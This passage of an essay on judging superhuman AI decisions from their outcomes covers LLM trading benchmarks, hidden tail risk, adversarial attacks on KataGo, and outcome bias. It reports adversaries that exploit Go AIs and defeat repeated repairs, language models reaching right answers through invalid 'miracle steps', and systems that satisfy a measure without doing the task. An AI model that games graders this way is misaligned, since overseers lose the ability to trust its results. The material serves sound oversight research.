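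The researchers had daily records of 2.4 million purchases and 2.0 million sales. For each sale, they asked what would have happened if the manager had raised the same cash by selling a random holding that the manager didn't trade that day. They didn't need to simulate this, because the expected return of a random holding is just the average return of all the holdings. The value of a sale is then

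average return of the holdings − return of the share sold,

measured over the following year and adjusted for risk factors. A positive number means that the manager got rid of a share that did worse than the others. For purchases, they compared the share bought with putting the money into a random existing holding.

The managers' purchases beat the random alternative by about 1.2 points over a year, with a standard error of 0.24. Their sales did 0.8 points worse than random, with a standard error of 0.20. The shortfall on sales stayed between about 0.5 and 1.0 points when the researchers adjusted for risk in other ways, left out shares that were hard to trade, or ignored the first week after each sale.

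Selling a random holding is a better comparison for these sales than the benchmark. These managers held shares they had chosen carefully, and most could not borrow, so they had to sell something to buy anything new. A share that beats the index after its sale may still have been the right one to sell if the others in the portfolio did even better.

Akepanidtaworn and colleagues think managers sold poorly because they paid too little attention to what they sold. Managers were over 50% more likely to sell their best and worst recent performers than shares with middling returns. When a company announced its earnings, managers looked at it more closely, and sales of its shares on those days did over 1.5 points better than on other days and beat the random alternative. One manager said that after a sale "I go through and delete the name" from the list of companies to research. Standard performance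 reports also reveal bad purchases more clearly than bad sales, so managers had little chance to learn from the results of their sales.

An overseer could use the same comparison on a superhuman trading system, because drawing a random alternative takes no skill. The comparison does require a list of options that were available and a way to learn what each would have earned, which public prices provide. But beating a random choice is a low standard, and a system could pass while regularly missing much better options. The method also judges only a type of decision rather than individual decisions, because it needs many examples. If the gap between a sold share and the average holding typically varies by 30 points over a year, it would take about 5,600 independent sales for a shortfall of 0.8 points to reach a t-statistic of 2.

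### AI models as traders

Since 2025, several groups have let language models trade in live markets. Live trading has an important advantage over testing on past prices, which a model may have learned during training.

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the research company Nof1. In Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the stated aim was to find out whether a language model could trade systematically with little guidance. In the first season, six models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 of real money for a little over two weeks, and they could borrow to enlarge their bets. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the balances at the end, on November 3, 2025:

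| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Qwen's winning return is no evidence of skill. The six returns have a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. If six models with no skill had returns that varied that much around zero, the best would typically gain about 44%, twice as much as Qwen did. The large losses are more informative, though mainly about how much risk the models took. A model can't lose over half its money in two weeks without betting too much of it, which would be a mistake for most investors even if the bets had paid off.

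*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) was a larger test, with 21 models over 50 trading days from August 18 to October 24, 2025. Each day, every model saw prices and news and decided how to divide its simulated money between shares in 15 large US companies and cash. It did the same for ten yes-or-no questions on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Each model therefore made about 50 allocation decisions per market.

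All 21 models made money on shares, with returns from 1.8% to 6.3%. But the S&P 500 index rose about 5% over the same weeks, so a model could have earned most of this by staying invested. The best Sharpe ratio was 2.64, which would be excellent over a decade, but over 50 days it gives a t-statistic of only about 1.2, before correcting for picking the best of 21 models. Because the models held many of the same shares, comparing them with each other is a somewhat more sensitive test than comparing each with cash. Even if their daily returns had a correlation of 0.9, chance would typically produce a gap of more than five percentage points between the best and worst of 21 equally good models. The actual gap was 4.5 points, so by this rough calculation it is no larger than chance would typically produce.

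The rankings in the two markets also disagree:

| Model | Return on US shares (rank) | Return on Polymarket (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +6.3% (1st) | −33.7% (15th) |
| o3 | +6.0% (2nd) | −54.8% (20th) |
| GPT-5 | +5.3% (3rd) | −24.0% (12th) |
| Grok 4 | +4.3% (7th) | +7.4% (2nd) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +3.6% (10th) | +20.5% (1st) |

Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the models' Sharpe ratios in the two markets and concluded that trading skill in one doesn't carry over to the other. Skill may not carry over, but two rankings made mostly of luck would also be nearly uncorrelated. They also concluded that general ability doesn't help a model trade, because the models' scores on a popular chatbot ranking had a correlation of 0.05 with their returns on shares and −0.38 with their returns on Polymarket. With 21 models, a correlation of −0.38 is within the range of chance,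 and noisy returns would hide a real relationship.

One day's result can be misleading. On October 10, during the test, US shares fell sharply and every model lost money. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the least because it had moved more of its portfolio into cash beforehand, but it finished second to last over the 50 days. Its smaller loss that day is weak evidence of foresight, because holding cash limits losses whenever shares fall, whether or not the model predicted the fall. Holding cash also reduces gains when shares rise.

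In their most useful check, Yu and colleagues recalculated each model's returns as if its portfolio each day had been the one it chose some days earlier. If the choices were random, the delay shouldn't matter. On Polymarket, delays of up to 16 days lowered returns by about two percentage points on average, while a two-day delay on shares made almost no difference. This suggests that the models responded usefully to news on Polymarket, even though 17 of the 21 lost money there. The evidence is thin, because all 21 models traded the same ten questions over the same weeks, and one well-timed reaction that they shared could account for much of the drop in returns.

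It is also unclear how much of a result is due to the model. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a live benchmark called Agent Market Arena, which runs the same models inside four agent programs that differ in how they use memory and handle risk. The choice of program affected the results more than the choice of model, so a ranking of models may partly reflect the software around them.

AI trading strategies have done worse in longer tests. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) introduced FINSABER, a system for retesting published strategies over two decades and more than 100 shares. The advantages that earlier papers had reported over short periods and a few shares mostly faded. The strategies were too cautious in rising markets and too bold in falling ones. One of them, FinMem, gained 34.6% in one FINSABER test and lost 48.4% in another.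 These retests use past prices, which a model may have partly memorized. Memorization should normally improve results, so it is unlikely to explain the poor ones, but it would have made good results difficult to trust.

An overseer therefore has to choose between a long record that a model may have seen before and a live record that is too short. None of these tests shows how well the stronger models of late 2026 can trade. Waiting for a longer live record is impractical, because developers replace models within months and a ratio of 0.5 takes 16 years to detect. Giving the model more independent questions would help much more. Yu and colleagues' Polymarket questions included whether the company Tether would become insolvent and whether its currency, USDT, would lose its fixed price, which are nearly the same bet. Several thousand unrelated questions that resolve within weeks could reveal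 a small but real forecasting skill before the model is out of date. *LiveMACE* (2026) grades how an agent works in live markets as well as what it earns, which brings back the problem of finding someone who can judge the process.

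## When good results conceal bad decisions

Collecting more results averages out ordinary luck but doesn't expose every bad decision. Some bad decisions lead to good results almost every time. Others cause harm that comes late, affects people the overseer isn't counting, or appears only against an opponent who knows where to look for the weakness. Most of these decisions leave some evidence outside the win rate, and an overseer who knows what to look for can often find it.

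### Rare large losses

Suppose a trading system makes a bet every month that has a 99% chance of earning 1 and a 1% chance of losing 150. It loses an average of 0.51 a month (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 150), so every bet is a bad decision. But the chance of five years without a loss is 0.99^60, or about 55%. If a thousand systems made this bet independently, about 547 would have a perfect record after five years, while the thousand together would lose about 30,600 on average.

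A clean record is weak evidence that a system isn't making such a bet. If an overseer starts out thinking the system is equally likely to be making this bet or a safe one that always earns 1, then after 60 clean months the overseer would still see a 35% chance that it is making this bet.

The earlier example, in which 300 straight successes made a failure rate above 1% unlikely, follows the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the true failure rate p could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Sixty months without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5% a month, five times the rate in the example.

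Whether that is good enough depends on the size of the loss. This bet breaks even if it loses once in 151 months, so an overseer would need about 450 months without a loss, or nearly 38 years, to be confident that the bet was worth making. In general, if a failure loses L times what a success gains, that confidence takes about 3L successes in a row. The rule also holds only if the trials are independent, and they are not when a hundred funds make the same bet through the same five calm years.

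Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners to show how good such a record can look. Its only strategy was to sell put options on the S&P 500, which are contracts that pay the buyer if the index falls below a set level. The fund chose levels about 7% below the current price, so in effect it sold insurance against a crash. Lo used actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999 to calculate its results:

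| | Imaginary fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Average month | +3.7% | +1.4% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

Anyone could have followed this strategy, and few investors would pay high fees for it if they knew what it was. The danger is not visible in the annual figures. The fund lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, nearly a third of its value in total, but it gained so much in the next two months that it finished the year up 87.3%.

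The monthly figures are more revealing because they show that the fund's losses grew much faster than the market's. In a month when the index fell 4.2%, the fund gained 0.3%. When the index fell 6.6%, the fund lost 10.7%, and when the index fell 8.9%, it lost 18.3%. Not every month fits the pattern neatly, but an overseer who noticed it should have asked how much the fund would lose if the index fell 20%. The S&P 500 fell that far in one day in October 1987, but no comparable fall happened in the fund's eight years.

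Some real funds showed a similar imbalance. From 1996 to 1999, Lo's index of hedge funds that invested in emerging-market shares rose only about 0.16% for each 1% rise in the S&P 500, but fell about 1.49% for each 1% fall. Comparing results in good and bad conditions is a simple test, although bad conditions are naturally rare in the data. Waiting for more data is seldom practical. Lo calculates that it would take 475 years to estimate the probability of an event that happens in 5% of years to within two percentage points either way.

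### Paying for results also pays imitators

Clients may not be able to discourage such strategies by changing how they pay managers. Foster and Young (2010) prove in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones by their returns alone. Their reasoning builds on an argument in *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2008) that an unskilled manager can copy a skilled manager's record.

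Suppose that safe investments earn nothing and that a skilled manager reliably earns 10% a year. An unskilled manager can imitate this record by using options to make a fair bet each year that gains 10% with a probability of 10/11, or about 91%, and otherwise loses the whole fund. After five years, about 62% of these imitators have exactly the skilled manager's record. If the fee is 20% of any gain, then on a fund of 100 the skilled manager earns 2 in the first year and the imitator can expect about 1.8. The imitator's clients can expect to break even before the fee and lose money after it.

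Holding back bonuses for five years doesn't solve the problem, because 62% of the imitators would still collect them. In this example, a penalty that deters the imitator also makes the job worthless to a skilled manager. A penalty of 20 for losing the fund would cancel the imitator's expected fee, but the client would need to hold 20 of the manager's own money in a safe account to make sure the manager could pay. A skilled manager could have earned 2 a year by investing that money, which is the same as the fee.

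Making managers invest in their own funds doesn't remove the incentive either, because an imitator's stake is just another fair bet and doesn't change the expected fee. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Young and Foster, 2008), a working-paper version, concludes that neither ownership stakes nor penalties can fully correct the problem, because of the derivatives market.

The argument assumes that clients see only returns, and that imitators can buy fairly priced bets of almost any shape and care only about their average pay. Some unskilled managers would be too afraid of ruin or disgrace to try imitating skilled ones. The argument is also about pay, and returns can still be evidence of skill. Fair bets can multiply a fund's money by 20 at most one time in 20, so a gain that large would be impressive from a manager the client had picked in advance, but much less so from the best of a thousand managers.

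Foster and Young think that reforms to pay will fail unless clients can also see managers' positions and strategies. Seeing the positions may not be enough. Lo describes a second imaginary fund that holds only shares and cash, buying more of a share as its price falls and selling as it rises. These trades reproduce the results of selling a put option, but a client who saw weekly positions in 500 different shares could easily mistake them for bargain hunting.

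To recognise the risk, the client needs to know how the fund would trade in a crash. An overseer of an AI trading system can find this out more easily, by running the system on invented prices. Cassar and Gerakos found that hedge funds using stress tests and a related risk measure more accurately predicted how they would perform in a falling market.

### Weaknesses that ordinary opponents never reach

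A good record covers only the situations that came up. KataGo's developers rate its networks from about two million games, but they warn that the ratings may be slightly inflated because all the games are between KataGo networks. By the rule of three, a kind of failure that never appeared in that many games is probably very rare against similar opponents. An attacker can play differently from those opponents, so the estimate may not hold.

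*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but this one played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult the copy's neural network to predict its replies. It began with early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first adversary got KataGo to end the game while it was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games, but only against a version of KataGo that chose moves without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked this tactic with a simple rule and repeated the training, and the new adversary found a much more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and leave it unprotected, then captured the ring. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings and 72%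 when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A pattern like this is a sign that a player has found a specific weakness instead of becoming stronger in general. People can use the weakness too. *Human games*, a page of games that accompanies the research, records that Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, beat a top program on a public Go server in 14 of 15 games.

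Players can easily teach a beginner how to defend against the attack, so it seemed likely that developers could teach KataGo. From December 2022, they started a small share of its training games from positions that showed the attack. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against these networks and tested two repairs of their own. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training the program to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type used in language models, in case the old design caused the weakness.

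| Program under attack | Positions it examined per move | Games the new adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of repair | 512 | 81% |
| Program after nine rounds of repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

A different adversary produced each of these results. The 91% came from a new attack that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, after which the rules prevented it from recapturing. The others came from variations on the ring attack. The repairs made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of its games against the nine-round program won only 4% once that program examined 4,096 positions per move. Winning 42% at 65,536 positions per move took a different adversary that had been trained for longer.

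Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. A program that never loses to a known attack may therefore be protected against only that attack, and an overseer has to run a new search for attacks to find out.

The same thing happened with a neural network that diagnoses errors in quantum computers. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that retraining cut the successes of a known attack by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A newly trained attacker then found a weak point that the old one had never used.

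Circular groups remain a problem for Go programs, according to Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with KataGo's creator. KataGo moved to transformers in the summer of 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* credits the new networks with "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but that describes ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost to a ring attack once they trained an adversary against it. A hybrid of the two designs, from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), resisted known ring positions better than a similar network of the older type, though Tseng and colleagues note that it was still vulnerable. A change of design is therefore not a strong reason to think the weakness has gone.

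How much these losses count against KataGo's moves in ordinary games is debatable. A move that leaves a ring exposed may do no harm against an opponent who will never attack it. For an overseer, the weakness matters if someone has a reason to look for it. A Go program used for study probably has few enemies, but a system that trades against other systems or defends a computer network has many.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

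A wrong method can give the right answer, which is one reason examiners ask students to show their working. Developers who train language models by grading their final answers usually reward a solution that reaches the right answer by a wrong method as much as a sound one.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies the ways a model can reach a correct answer through invalid reasoning. One is numerical coincidence. In one solution the model found the wrong values of m and n, but the problem asked only for m + n, and 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 are both 29. Another is the "miracle step", in which invalid work suddenly jumps to the correct answer. One model solved a wrong equation, got x = −827, and on the next line wrote the correct answer, x = 73.

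*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) found that models often reached correct answers to olympiad problems through flawed reasoning. Its graders looked for circular arguments and invalid inferences. When they checked a solution step by step, they judged each step using only the problem and the steps before it, so a correct final answer could not affect their judgment of earlier steps.

An earlier study, cited in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), measured a gap of about 16 percentage points between how often models gave the right answer and how often their reasoning was correct. If a model with that gap answers 80% of questions correctly, at least one in five of its correct answers rests on faulty reasoning. The 2026 paper finds that the gap shrinks in the largest and best models, so 16 points is probably too high for the strongest models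 of late 2026. But the models it tested were still much better at guessing whether a proof was correct than at justifying the verdict in detail. Yes-or-no questions are an especially poor test of reasoning because guessing gives the right answer half the time.

Most of these measurements come from mathematics, where each step is either valid or not. In an older example, researchers quoted in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* found that BERT, an early language model, had learned statistical patterns in logic puzzles instead of how to reason through them. Valid steps are harder to define in medicine and business, so similar gaps are harder to measure there, though they may well be larger. In the Nairobi clinics, most patients recovered whether or not reviewers found an error in their treatment.

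Invalid written steps don't always mean that the answer was a lucky guess. The model that jumped from −827 to 73 may have memorised the answer, or it may have worked it out correctly without writing down how. An overseer can partly distinguish these explanations by changing the numbers in the problem. A model that guessed or memorised the answer will usually fail on the new version, while a model that worked it out will usually succeed.

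Checking the steps has problems too. The survey *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that graders may reject sound reasoning over a small rounding error, and that checking intermediate steps takes a lot of computing and often human help. In mathematics, a computer-checked proof avoids most of these problems because the software rejects any invalid step, but nothing similar exists for a business plan.

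### Mistakes that later play repairs

A strong player can make a mistake and still win, especially against a weak opponent. Suppose a mistake lowers a program's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 30%. By the earlier formula, detecting the difference would take about 90 games with the mistake and 90 without it. Against a much weaker opponent, the same mistake might lower the chance of winning only from 99% to 98%, and detecting that would take about 2,300 games with it and 2,300 without. Superhuman systems mostly face weaker opponents and easy tasks, so this kind of mistake is especially hard to detect from their records.

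The margin of a win can give a clue to bad decisions that the win alone conceals. In July 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by 4.5 points in a game he began with two extra stones. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, put the value of this head start at about 17 points. Shin therefore gave up about 12 points over the game. He said he had thought midway through that he was going to lose, before he found the right move.

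A shrinking margin is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because a player who is far ahead may sensibly give up points to avoid complications. Comparing rollouts from just before and just after a drop in the estimated chance of winning is more informative. Both sides in these rollouts need to be equally strong, so that neither can make up for the drop by outplaying the other.

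### Harm after or outside the measured result

Suppose a system that runs a factory stops servicing the machines, which saves 10,000 a year on each. Nothing breaks for two years. In the third year, one in five machines fails, at a cost of 200,000 each. Over three years the decision saves 30,000 per machine, but the failures cost an average of 40,000 per machine. An overseer who checks after two years sees a saving of 20,000 per machine and no failures.

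A larger sample would help reveal a rare loss but not a delayed one. A thousand independent copies of the monthly bet would produce about ten large losses in the first month on average, but ten thousand unserviced machines would still show nothing wrong after two years. If the owner then replaced the system with a newer one, the failures would appear in the newer system's record, and the overseer might blame the newer system for them.

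The mistake is to treat the second year as the end. The factory still has value then, but less than before because the machines are worn. An overseer who has to judge early should also estimate the value of the situation the system leaves behind. For the factory, an engineer could inspect the machines. In other cases, the overseer can look at debts, postponed repairs or patients' test results. If nobody knows which warning signs matter, the only option is to track the results of some old decisions for much longer, as the audits of cancer surgery did when they counted deaths at 90 days as well as 30.

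Other harms go unrecorded because they fall on people nobody is counting, such as the high-risk bypass patients whom many New York heart surgeons were reluctant to operate on. To catch these harms, an overseer has to start from everyone the decision could have affected and check whether the mix of cases changed. More generally, a decision can score well by satisfying the measure without accomplishing the task.

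### Near misses

A near miss is an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. It should make an overseer more worried, but people tend to find it reassuring. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers and organisations fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. They distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate. A near miss can lower the felt risk without giving any reason to lower the calculated risk.

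How people interpret a near miss seems to matter. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took more risks. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, adds that most people who have never had a serious accident take this as evidence that precautions are unnecessary.

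Near misses are useful because they happen more often than disasters. Suppose an AI system has carried out 200 switching operations on a power grid without a blackout. By the rule of three, the blackout rate could still be as high as 1.5%. But engineers find in the logs that every safeguard except the last one failed in 20 of the operations, and they know from testing that the last one fails 4% of the time. The estimated blackout rate is therefore 10% × 4% = 0.4%, or one in 250 operations. A system with that rate would get through 200 operations without a blackout about 45% of the time.

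This calculation works only if the 4% applies in the conditions that made the other safeguards fail. If a storm disabled those, it might disable the last one too, and the true risk would be higher. But some apparent near misses are successes. If the last safeguard was built for exactly this situation and almost never fails, the event shows that the design works. An overseer should therefore ask what prevented the failure and how often it would do so again.

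### What would expose each kind

| Kind of concealment | Why results miss it | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare large losses | Most records end before the loss comes | Losses that grow faster than conditions worsen; running the policy through an invented crash |
| Copied records | Bets on unlikely disasters can reproduce a skilled manager's returns | Knowing the strategy as well as the positions |
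| Weaknesses that ordinary opponents never reach | The situations that trigger them don't come up | New adversaries trained against the current system after every repair |
| Right answers from wrong reasoning | The grader sees only the answer | Checking the steps; changing the details of the problem |
| Success at the measure and not the task | The measure records a success | A second measure that the system wasn't trained on |
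| Mistakes that later play repairs | A stronger player can win anyway | Drops in the estimated value; continuing the game between equals |
| Delayed harm | The record closes too early | The condition of what the system leaves behind; longer follow-up |
| Harm outside the measure | Nobody counts the people affected | Counting everyone the decision could have affected, including rejected cases |
| Near misses | The record counts them as successes | Logging failed safeguards and asking what prevented the disaster |

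## How people misjudge decisions once they know the result

Even when no failures are concealed, people judge the same choice to be wiser after a success than after a failure. This outcome bias is easy to confuse with sensible reasoning, because an overseer who knows less than the decision-maker should give the result some weight. The mistake is to give it more weight than the likelihood ratio justifies.

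### When a result should change the verdict

Suppose a medical system recommends an operation after reading scans that its overseer can't interpret. A sound recommendation carries a 4% risk of death, and a careless one carries 12%. The overseer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that this recommendation was careless, and then the patient dies. A death is three times as likely after a careless recommendation, so the overseer should raise that estimate to 25%. If the patient had lived, the overseer should have lowered it to about 9%.

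A radiologist who can read the scans already has the relevant information, so learning that the patient died shouldn't change their verdict. It should change the overseer's, but the overseer can still overreact. Someone who goes from 10% to 80% sure that the recommendation was careless has treated the death as 36 times as likely after a careless recommendation as after a careful one, when it was only three times as likely.

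Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how something ended overestimate how likely that result would have seemed to someone who didn't know. This mistake is called hindsight bias. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2011) mentions polls in which voters predicted an election result and, a day later, remembered their predictions as closer to the actual result than they were. A judge with hindsight bias thinks the system should have predicted the death, while one with outcome bias may accept that the risk was only 4% and still mark the decision down.

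Hindsight bias and outcome bias often occur together. In a mock malpractice case that Lefgren and colleagues cite, participants judged the therapist of a potentially violent patient. They showed hindsight bias about what the therapist should have known and outcome bias about what the therapist should have done.

Some of what looks like hindsight bias is reasonable. Before the death, the overseer's best estimate of the risk was 4.8%, the weighted average of 4% and 12%. After the death it should be 6%, because the death makes it more likely that the recommendation was careless. A judge who is unsure of the odds should always raise their estimate of how likely a result was after learning that it happened. But an overseer who decides that the risk must have been 30% is biased, because neither kind of recommendation carries a risk above 12%.

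For the overseer of a superhuman system, the result is nearly always relevant, but it may be very weak evidence. The likelihood ratio depends on how much worse bad decisions turn out than good ones, and the overseer's ignorance doesn't increase it. If careless recommendations raised the risk of death only from 4% to 5%, a death should raise the overseer's suspicion that the recommendation was careless only from 10% to about 12%. Strong systems mostly make small errors like this.

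The overseer also has to guess the two risks, since anyone who could calculate them could probably judge the recommendation directly. Hindsight bias can distort a guess made after the death. Baron and Hershey suspect that even when people have good reason to use a result because they don't know the full context, they may give it too much weight.

### Experiments with identical decisions

An experiment can demonstrate outcome bias only if its subjects have no good reason to use the result when judging the decision. Baron and Hershey ensured this by telling their subjects all the odds that the decision-maker knew. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died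 from it. The students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

Across seven matched pairs of cases, students rated the successes 0.70 points higher than the failures. The true effect may be larger, because every student rated both versions and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have considered the outcomes. Seven said no, but those seven had still shown the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

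Another experiment used gambles, where nobody could suspect that the decision-maker had private information. A man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, and 40 people rated his choice from −30 to +30:

| His choice | What happened | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| Gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| Certain $200 | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |
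| Certain $200 | The gamble would have lost | 15.1 |

The last two rows show that people also react to the result of the option not taken. This can also distort judgements of investments, where the rejected option's result is public.

In the last of the five experiments, the bias led people to prefer the worse decision-maker. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards, and that a red card would win $20 for each of them. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix of red and black. The classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck was less than half red, but not after a red card. A classmate who lost both times had therefore chosen better than one who won both times. Yet after two wins, 13 students became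 more willing to let the classmate decide for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

These studies were small, but a much larger one confirms the main result. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the patient lived and 0.45 when he died, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations. When the patient himself had made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90.

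Most of these participants thought the outcome should count, so they were at least following their own standard. Only 44 thought it shouldn't, and even they gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. The larger effect for physicians might be partly legitimate, because people may assume that a doctor knew more than the description included. Baron and Hershey had tried to rule this out in another experiment. They told subjects that the physician had no further information and didn't perform the operation, and they excluded ratings from anyone who thought outcomes should count. The gap was then about 3 points on a 60-point scale, compared with 3.5 to 5 in an earlier experiment with similar cases, so these changes probably reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

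Knowing the result also affects experts' judgments. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which the anaesthetic had harmed the patient. They wrote a second version of each case, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. The reviewers were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was permanent. Part of this difference could be reasonable, since reviewers may suspect that a short summary of a very bad case has left something out. But reviewers in an audit who see only the worst results are still likely to find more bad care than they would have found in the same records with better results.

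The evidence is weaker for moral judgements. A 2010 experiment found that people consider the same choice less ethical when it turns out badly by chance, but the main analysis in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* didn't reproduce this.

### Coaches and goalscorers

Professionals show outcome bias in their own work, even though their mistakes have serious consequences. The working paper by Lefgren and colleagues covers American football, and the published version, *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, covers basketball. Both versions compare teams that had just won narrowly with teams that had just lost narrowly. A one-point win is hardly better evidence that a team is playing well than a one-point loss, because nearly all the useful information in the result is in the final margin.

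Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, written by one of the researchers, gives the basketball results from over 20,000 games. Coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, even though teams that lost by one point and teams that won by one point had nearly the same record over the five games before and the five games after. Coaches also reacted to luck in their opponents' free throws, which they can't control. When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, coaches were about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up.

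Lefgren and colleagues describe the bias as a small change to Bayes' rule. An unbiased coach who is unsure about the current game plan updates the odds that it is right using only the margin of the last game. A biased coach also multiplies the odds by some factor k after a win and divides them by k after a loss, although the margin already includes that information. Suppose the right plan wins by 3 points on average, the wrong plan loses by 3, and margins have a standard deviation of 12 points. A coach who is 60% confident in the plan should be 61% confident after winning by one point and 59% after losing by one point, and should keep the plan either way. With k = 2, the coach is 76% confident after the win but 42% after the loss, and so drops the plan after the loss. After a 30-point win or loss, the same bias rarely changes the decision, because the margin alone is strong enough evidence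 to settle it.

Data from 5,661 football games show the same pattern in how often teams pass. Coaches even changed their attacking strategy after the defence had played badly. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the bias again in men's professional basketball, as well as in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, though it has weakened over time. A coach who changes the line-up after a narrow loss may just be trying to look decisive to the team's owners. The bias would then be mainly the owners', but the coach would still be changing plans for no good reason.

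In football (soccer), a ball that hits the goalpost can go in or bounce away, which creates almost a natural experiment. Gauriot and Page (2019) studied more than 13,000 such shots in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, of which 2,387 went in and 10,679 didn't, according to The Conversation. They matched each goal with misses taken from within 45 centimetres of the same spot, and found no visible difference in the players' skill or performance. But journalists gave the scorers much higher match ratings, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next match. The scorers' later performance didn't justify the extra time.

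Under the economist Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle, an employer should reward a result to the extent that it is likely to signal performance. Paying strikers for goals makes sense because a goal is usually a good signal. But once everyone has seen a shot hit the post, whether it went in is a poor signal, because the shot itself is better evidence. Similarly, an overseer who has good direct evidence about a decision should give the result much less weight.

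People also misjudge how much success chance alone would produce. *Chance neglect in performance judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026) tested 1,387 people in China and the United States with examples such as predicting a baby's sex, where a guess is right about half the time. Many participants underestimated how often guessing succeeds. Those who knew the figure often failed to compare an expert's record with it. An overseer could make the same mistake with a system that is right about 95% of insurance claims if 95% of claims are routine, because a system that called every claim routine would do just as well.

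### AI judges and AI learners

Language models now do much of the judging, and they have some of these biases too. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, cites a replication of a study on legal responsibility in which hindsight affected language models much more than people. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known faults of AI judges, meaning that a judge overlooks errors in the reasoning and checks only whether the final result is correct. But results differ a lot between models and tests, and *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes earlier findings on classic human biases in language models as mixed.

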